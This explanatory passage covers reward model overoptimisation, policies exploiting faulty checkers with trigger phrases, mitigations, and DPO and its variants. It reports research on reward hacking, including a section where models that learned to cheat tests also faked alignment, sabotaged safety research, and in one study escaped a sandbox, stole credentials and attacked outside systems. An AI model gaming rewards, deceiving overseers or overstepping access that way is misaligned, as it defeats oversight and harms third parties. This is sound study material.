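Researchers had often seen this rise and fall, but measuring it with human judgements would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

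The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the proxy and on the method. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\gamma$ means an earlier decline. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and has vanished at twice that distance. In the other, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$ and declines more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement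 learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs.)

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\gamma$, so they withstood more optimisation. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

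Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*: strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

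The experiment probably understates the problem because it used the gold model to define what was good, which left out any gap between annotators' choices and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also considered their policies too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for policies that could.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but did not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the limit on KL divergence, the gain in intended reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

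$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the intended reward across answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

Both limits arise because the best of $n$ normally distributed values grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. A policy that must stay within $K$ of its starting point can't reach far into the upper tail. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, so the data can't be used to identify anything better than the best of those. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that reach this bound up to a constant factor, so the bound can't be tightened by more than that.

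Extra data helps surprisingly little, because the data-limited gain grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$ if we ignore $p$ and the small constants. The logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%. The increase is larger when comparisons carry over poorly between prompts. With $p$ at 1%, the full formula gives an increase of about 80%, because a thousand comparisons would cover only about 20 relevant answers.

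The law also implies that the KL limit should scale with $\log(pM)$. A tighter limit wastes data, while a looser one risks overoptimisation for no further gain.

The theory assumes that the intended rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, that the comparison pairs were chosen without knowledge of those rewards, and that the starting policy does not favour good answers. Real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, and the theory captures this only through $p$.

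Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply 600 to 300,000 comparisons, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them, and recorded the highest gain each proxy achieved on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Returns clearly diminish steeply, but the first two formulas fit almost equally well. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted the gain significantly more accurately than $\log M$. When the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, the fit was slightly worse, and for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted marginally better.

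The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy or use human preferences. They sampled at most 8,192 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.0. With $p$ at 1, that divergence would be the tighter limit for any dataset of more than a few thousand comparisons. The experiments therefore test the growth with data more directly than the switch between the two limits.

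### When a false positive becomes exploitable

A reward model's errors are hard to trace one by one, so Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an exact checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, then measured single-attempt accuracy on 500 new questions:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
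|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The policies learned to avoid the format that caused false negatives, and training then continued almost normally. They also learned to trigger the false positives. When the trigger was "Certainly", they put the word in front of their ordinary working, which was mostly correct. Soon every answer passed, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. When the trigger was "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. No program ran, and the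 reward reinforced a way of answering that was almost always wrong.

A trigger has to appear before training can reinforce it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with a model that already followed instructions, it never wrote "python", and its training looked like training with the exact checker. To measure what a trigger brings with it, they take all the answers that contain it and average the advantages that the exact checker would have given them. They call this average the trigger's conditional advantage. A positive value means that answers containing the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

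| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. With the trigger "reason step by", the policy only repeated its instructions. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared before training could reinforce them. Triggers with a positive value became more common along with correct working and led to a plateau, even if they started rare.

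The trigger must also pay. Suppose ordinary answers are right with probability $c$, answers with the trigger are right with probability $c_t$, and the trigger gets a wrong answer accepted with probability $q$. Using the trigger earns more on average when

$$c_t + q\,(1-c_t) > c$$

A trigger that leaves accuracy unchanged, as "Certainly" nearly does, raises expected reward for any $q$ above zero, but one that ruins the answer, as "python" does, raises it only while $q$ exceeds the accuracy of ordinary answers. This fits what happened when Egashira and colleagues made the errors less reliable. When "python" worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with the exact checker. With "Certainly", less reliable errors raised the plateau.

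A checker's error rate before training is a poor guide to how well the policy will turn out. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, gave fewer false positives at the start than one that accepted both. Yet the policy trained with the one-sided checker ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed every estimate in the same direction.

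The task was simple and the triggers artificial, but policies have found similar weaknesses in real model judges. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which a stock opening phrase was enough to pass, and 94% of the policy's outputs became that phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Process reward models have failed too. Using one to reward whole solutions cut a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%. In a separate test, 43% of the reward that a policy had gained from such a model disappeared when its solutions were reworded, so much of the gain had come from style. (Rubric judges can fail more gradually, as the rise in wrongly credited criteria showed.)

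### What rewarded exploits teach beyond the task

Learning an exploit may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose tests they could cheat. Models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims, although training had not rewarded any of this. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the experiment's design and repeats part of it with another model.

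Inoculation prompting was the most reliable measure Anthropic tried for preventing cheating from spreading into other kinds of misconduct. It involves telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on the task. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer conflicts with its instructions, which may be why it does not spread.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and instructions that hinted at ways to get past them. They then gave the model simulated situations in which it could, for example, frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. The five runs without inoculation ended with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than those of runs that never learned to cheat. With inoculation, the scores were close to those of models that hadn't cheated.

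They also tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful for finding flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. Part of the difference predated reinforcement learning, because the documents had already made the model more likely to interfere with monitoring. A model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn from being rewarded for it.

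The benefit of inoculation is not settled. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks. They report that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found emergent misalignment but no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

Anthropic's larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), found a narrower but more severe effect. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without Anthropic's efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

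The model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. The contrast with the 2025 study suggests that rewarded exploits don't always generalise in the same way. Here the model seems to have learned to pursue reward by almost any means. Ordinary alignment tests would easily miss this because they often offer no reward to pursue.

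### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the policy got a higher proxy score for the same KL divergence but no higher gold score. The penalty worked like early stopping because it only made the gold score settle earlier, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

A KL limit does little to prevent an exploit that the starting model already produces fairly often. If 10% of its answers contain a trigger, making all of them contain it requires a KL divergence of only $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Choosing the best of 26 answers produces about the same divergence. A limit loose enough to allow useful learning may therefore also allow the exploit.

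Early stopping can preserve a gain that further optimisation would destroy, but developers need a trusted measure of quality to find the peak, because the proxy score keeps rising after quality starts to fall. Early stopping also can't help when quality has plateaued, because the useful learning has already ended.

### Distrusting unusual answers

Developers can instead lower the scores of answers that the evaluator is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity:

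$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y)$$

The penalty $u$ is the squared error of a small network trained on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

They had Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 answers per question. The table shows the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512:

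| Selection method | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline in school mathematics, and it also helped on the other two tests even though the network had trained only on school mathematics. But choosing the most familiar answer, without using the reward model's score, worked best on those two tests. Some of the improvement may come from relying less on a poor reward model. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy against the penalised score, and a policy trained that way might learn to write bad answers that look familiar.

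Combining several reward models in an ensemble is a similar precaution. If only one of them overrates an answer, taking the average or the lowest score limits the damage. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which this reduced overoptimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble cannot catch a mistake that all its members share, and such mistakes can be common, as with the nine judges worth about two votes.

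### Updating and checking the evaluator

Fresh verdicts on the policy's latest answers can correct an evaluator where it has become unreliable. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If developers replace the reward model at regular intervals, so that training has $k$ equal stages, the gold score at distance $d$ should rise by

$$\gamma\,d\log k$$

At the distance where a single reward model would reach its peak, two stages would give 1.69 times its gain and four would give 2.39 times. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up across stages. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail when the stages become very short. Refreshing the reward model would also not remove the loss from random errors, which $\alpha$ reflects.

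Direct evidence supports retraining judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a judge on phrases known to fool it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. A fresh search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so the benefit of one round of retraining may not last.

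Occasional checks by a trusted evaluator can also help. Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on every tenth training step and the faulty one on the rest. For errors that had caused a plateau, this turned the plateau into a delay. The policy kept using the trigger, so the faulty checker passed everything and gave the policy nothing to learn from, while the exact checker still rewarded correct working. With "python", one exact step in ten only slowed the collapse, because the other nine kept rewarding bad answers. Preventing the collapse took an exact check on every second step, which would be expensive wherever trusted verdicts come from people.

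Developers can sometimes remove the opportunity to exploit graders. Gupta and Joshi report that, in tests of agents that use tools, stricter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. In another audit, an automated process repaired nine of eleven exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. Neither result shows how a policy would behave after long training against the repaired graders. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour, but that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

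## Training directly on preference pairs

Developers who fit a reward model to comparisons turn verdicts into scores, then use the scores to train the policy, which can exploit errors in the scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the verdicts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the usual comparisons and KL penalty lead to a loss that contains no separate reward model and needs no sampling during training. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tulu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

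### How the reward model drops out

The derivation starts from the objective of reinforcement learning, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any prompt, the policy that maximises it has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy does better, because the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals

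$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy cannot affect the left-hand term, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. In the pencil example, the four answers start at 25% each and have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A and B 37% each and C and D 13% each.

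With four answers, $Z(x)$ is easy to compute. A language model can write far too many answers for anyone to add them all up, so the formula cannot be used directly. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a score called the implicit reward:

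$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

It is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, with implicit rewards $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_c - \hat r_r)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward as the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a reward written this way can represent every set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express.

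### One pair in numbers

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. The table shows two policies that training might produce.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference in implicit reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen answer rises | −38 | −44 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Both answers fall | −45 | −51 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

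In the middle row, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 6, a difference of 8, which $\beta$ scales to 0.8. In the bottom row, both have fallen, but the difference is still 8, so the loss is the same even though the chosen answer is now about 150 times less likely than it was at the start.

Each training step changes the parameters in proportion to

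$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)\,(g_c - g_r)$$

Here $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the directions that make the chosen and rejected answers more probable, so the bracket makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less so. The factor before the bracket is largest for pairs in the wrong order, as with a reward model. Leaving $\beta$ aside, it is 0.5 for an untrained pair, 0.31 once the chosen answer leads by 0.8, and 0.69 if it trails by 0.8. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

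DPO's implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the start of training, so the chosen answer can have the higher reward while the rejected answer is still more probable. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that, after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

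In practice, both answers often lose probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that the loss constrains only the margin between them, not where the remaining probability goes. *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards while training a model that handles both images and text. The chosen answers' reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25, so nearly all of the margin came from lowering the reward of the rejected answers.

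In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of the chosen answers "likelihood displacement". They reproduced it with one prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most. The effect can be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but variants such as "yes" replaced it.

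Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, as a toy example shows. Suppose the model scores words only by how negative they are, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. The update follows the chosen word's score minus the rejected word's, which is 1 − 2 = −1, so it makes the model's output less negative. This favours "No" over "Never", but it favours "Yes" most of all. The more the chosen and rejected answers have in common, the more of the useful signal this subtraction cancels.

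Razin and colleagues extend the argument to longer answers with a similarity measure based on the model's internal representations. They sorted the pairs in a public dataset by this measure and trained on 512 at a time. Chosen answers lost the most probability in the most similar pairs and gained probability in the least similar. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the effect.

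They also found a case where displacement did serious harm. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs only trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on just the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

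Displacement probably has other causes besides similarity. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several explanations, including the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. If developers have already trained the reference model to match the chosen answers, any move away from that model must lower those answers' average log-probability. This cannot fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues also saw it in models without this earlier stage.

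Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the loss. They prove that the same loss results from an objective that penalises changes in probability only for answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policies for that objective cut the probability of every answer in the dataset to at most 37% of its original value. DPO's loss does not rule out such a policy, though training may not reach one.

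Displacement matters most when few answers are acceptable. If one good poem loses probability, another good poem may well gain it, but on a mathematics problem most other answers are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

### What the main variants change

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO replaces it with a squared error around a target margin, so it penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. Other variants, such as CPO and ORPO, drop the reference model and add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), such a term largely stopped the chosen answers from losing probability. SquaredPO, by Pipano and colleagues, keeps the reference model but increases $\beta$ for an answer as it becomes less likely, which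 counteracts the drop in probability. It was competitive with DPO.

SimPO also drops the reference model and changes the score to an average per token, with a required margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Averaging matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. A 100-token answer at −0.8 per token totals −80, while a 40-token answer at −1 per token totals −40, even though the longer answer is more probable per token. Without averaging, the loss would force the policy to inflate the probability of long chosen answers. Meng and colleagues found that removing the averaging produced longer and worse text.

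KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, does not need pairs at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, label each answer good or bad and maximise

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z - \rho)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, $z$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of label. A good answer must gain more than this baseline, and a bad one must gain less. If all four answers to the pencil question had passed, DPO would have had no pass-fail pair, but KTO could still use all four verdicts. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even after the researchers removed up to 90% of the good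 examples.

Meng and colleagues compared these methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the same prompts and pairs of the model's own answers. Both tests measure the share of comparisons won against a stronger model, and the AlpacaEval figure is adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Main change from DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| DPO | – | 26.8% | 16.3% |
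| IPO | fixed target margin | 20.3% | 16.2% |
| KTO | single answers, good or bad | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| CPO | no reference model, imitation term | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| ORPO | no reference model, imitation term, odds ratio | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| SimPO | no reference model, average per token, margin | 32.1% | 21.0% |

SimPO clearly leads on one test, while CPO is slightly ahead on the other. The remaining methods also rank differently on the two tests. Lambert concludes that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

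### How the selection rule shapes the lesson

Most current preference data starts as scores from a model judge or a reward model. For the comparison above, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, scored them, and paired the best with the worst. The Tulu 3 team used GPT-4o to score answers from several models, then paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. Developers may also require a minimum gap between the scores, as DeepSeek did.

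These rules decide what a pair can teach. Suppose a judge scores four answers to the question about a burned finger:

| Answer | Content | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | cool water, warning signs, much general advice | 320 | 9 |
| Complete | cool water, warning signs | 110 | 8 |
| Partial | cool water | 100 | 7 |
| Unsafe | butter | 90 | 3 |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives a pair in which the long response is preferred to the unsafe one. These responses differ in treatment, warning signs and length (by 230 words), and the verdict does not show which difference mattered. Pairing the partial response with the unsafe one isolates the treatment, and pairing the complete response with the partial one isolates the warning signs. A minimum score gap of 2 would discard the pair of complete and partial responses, but it would also discard the pair of long and complete responses,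 which teaches the model little except to prefer length.

Consistent differences between chosen and rejected answers add up over a dataset, while differences that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel out. For example, if the chosen answer is usually longer, the policy learns to write longer answers, regardless of what the judge was supposed to reward.

A wide score gap does make the labels more reliable. The evaluator in the previous section made random errors as large as the variation in quality. If developers pair two of its scored answers at random, the higher-scoring one is better 75% of the time. If they pair the highest-scoring of five answers with the lowest-scoring, that rises to about 92%. But if the errors come from a preference for long answers, the average differences in quality and length within a pair both double, from 0.8 to 1.6 standard deviations. Selecting pairs by score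 therefore removes many random errors but teaches the model a systematic error more strongly.

Developers can select pairs of similar length or correct for length in the loss. R-DPO, another variant, adds to the margin a term proportional to the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's. When the chosen answer is longer, this term increases the margin, so the pair has less influence on the policy.

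The pairs in public datasets are not always selected carefully. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, rescored five of these datasets with an independent reward model. In four, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs, though some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes. They also built a mixture from all five, selecting pairs partly by the size of the score gap. The mixture was 30% smaller than the Tulu 3 dataset, the best of the five overall, and gave better results on key benchmarks.

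Developers also have to decide which model should write the answers. On-policy pairs contain answers from the model being trained, so making a rejected answer less probable corrects a mistake that model is likely to make. According to Lambert, datasets from around the time of Tulu 3, in late 2024, suggested that at least some answers should come from the model being trained. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 later instead used Qwen 3 32B for every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B for every rejected one.

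### Learning from two weak answers

Those two projects relied on an idea called delta learning, that the difference between two answers can matter more than how good either one is. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, first tested it by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading, because the pairs favored more headings without setting a limit. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

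They then applied this to general ability, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model before its preference training. They took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one in the same family. Nobody judged the individual answers. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score after training |
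|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

Training on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model thus worked as well as training on a dataset that drew on models with about 70 billion parameters and roughly $10,000 of judging by GPT-4o. About a third of the best result's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model rates chat answers, but mathematics scores also rose sharply.

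Judging the larger model's answer to be better is crude, but it matched GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of the pairs. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average score by 0.4 points, while training it on the reversed pairs lowered the score by 0.7. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the score by 1.2.

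A proof for a much simpler learner helps explain this. Geng and colleagues consider a linear classifier and measure skill by how closely its parameters point in the ideal direction, with 1 as a perfect match. Training on pairs moves the student along the difference between two teachers, and the useful part of that movement is proportional to

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the skill of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. With teachers at 0.3 and 0.1 and a student at 0.6, this is 0.128, so the student can improve although it is better than both. The teachers' errors also affect the update, but with many parameters they rarely point the same way as the student's. The useful signal shrinks as the student improves, and is only 0.038 for a student at 0.9. The proof requires training to stop before the student starts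 to learn the teachers' errors.

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap in quality between the paired models' answers widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Chosen and rejected answers both lost probability during training. The researchers suggest that displacement does more harm here because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own.

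### Which gap matters

The gap between two models is an average, and the gap within individual pairs of their answers can vary greatly. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied the two gaps separately, using mathematics problems and Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model. To vary the gap between models, they took all rejected answers from the same 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen answers from increasingly capable models. As this gap widened, results on mathematics barely changed, but those on science and programming improved steadily.

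A model judge measured the gap within each pair by rating both solutions on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The gap in step coherence was the most consistently useful guide for choosing pairs.

In another test, all the answers came from one 4-billion-parameter model, and only the correctness of the final answers varied:

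| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | 57.26% |
| incorrect | incorrect | 57.09% |
| correct | correct | 56.72% |
| incorrect | correct | 56.63% |

On mathematics, all four versions beat the starting model's 71.1%, with scores from 71.9% to 73.0%. The version trained to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones scored highest, but even the version trained on the reversed pairs improved on the starting model.

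Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. That fits the results of selecting pairs by coherence, but it does not easily explain the reversed pairs, because wrong answers usually come from worse reasoning and preferring them should teach the model to reason worse. Some of the gain may come from DPO training on such solutions regardless of which one is chosen, but this was not tested with randomly assigned labels. The differences are also small. The reversed pairs are therefore poor evidence that labels don't matter, particularly since reversal did harm in the experiments by Geng and colleagues, where it meant preferring the answers of a clearly weaker model.

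### DPO or reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues reported that, in models with at most 6 billion parameters, DPO was at least as good as reinforcement learning with PPO for controlling sentiment, writing summaries and holding short dialogues. Later comparisons mostly favour reinforcement learning, including some that gave both methods the same data, but Lambert describes DPO as only slightly behind.

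Fresh data probably explains much of the difference. A fixed set of pairs becomes outdated as the policy changes. Training on it may keep lowering the probability of rejected answers that the policy no longer produces, while new kinds of mistakes go unjudged. Reinforcement learning collects verdicts on the policy's current answers at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed that advantage by running a version of PPO on a fixed dataset, with rewards of +1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones. This version did about as well as DPO on every model except the largest.

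DPO can also use fresh data. Online DPO samples new answers from the current policy and obtains verdicts on them during training. A related method, D2PO, uses a reward model to label the new pairs. This recovers some of the benefit of reinforcement learning but gives up part of DPO's simplicity, because developers again need an evaluator throughout training. Many developers use an evaluator even to prepare a fixed dataset, and Meng and colleagues got much better results by choosing their pairs with a stronger reward model. A fixed dataset limits the policy's search for answers that the evaluator wrongly prefers, though overoptimisation can still occur.

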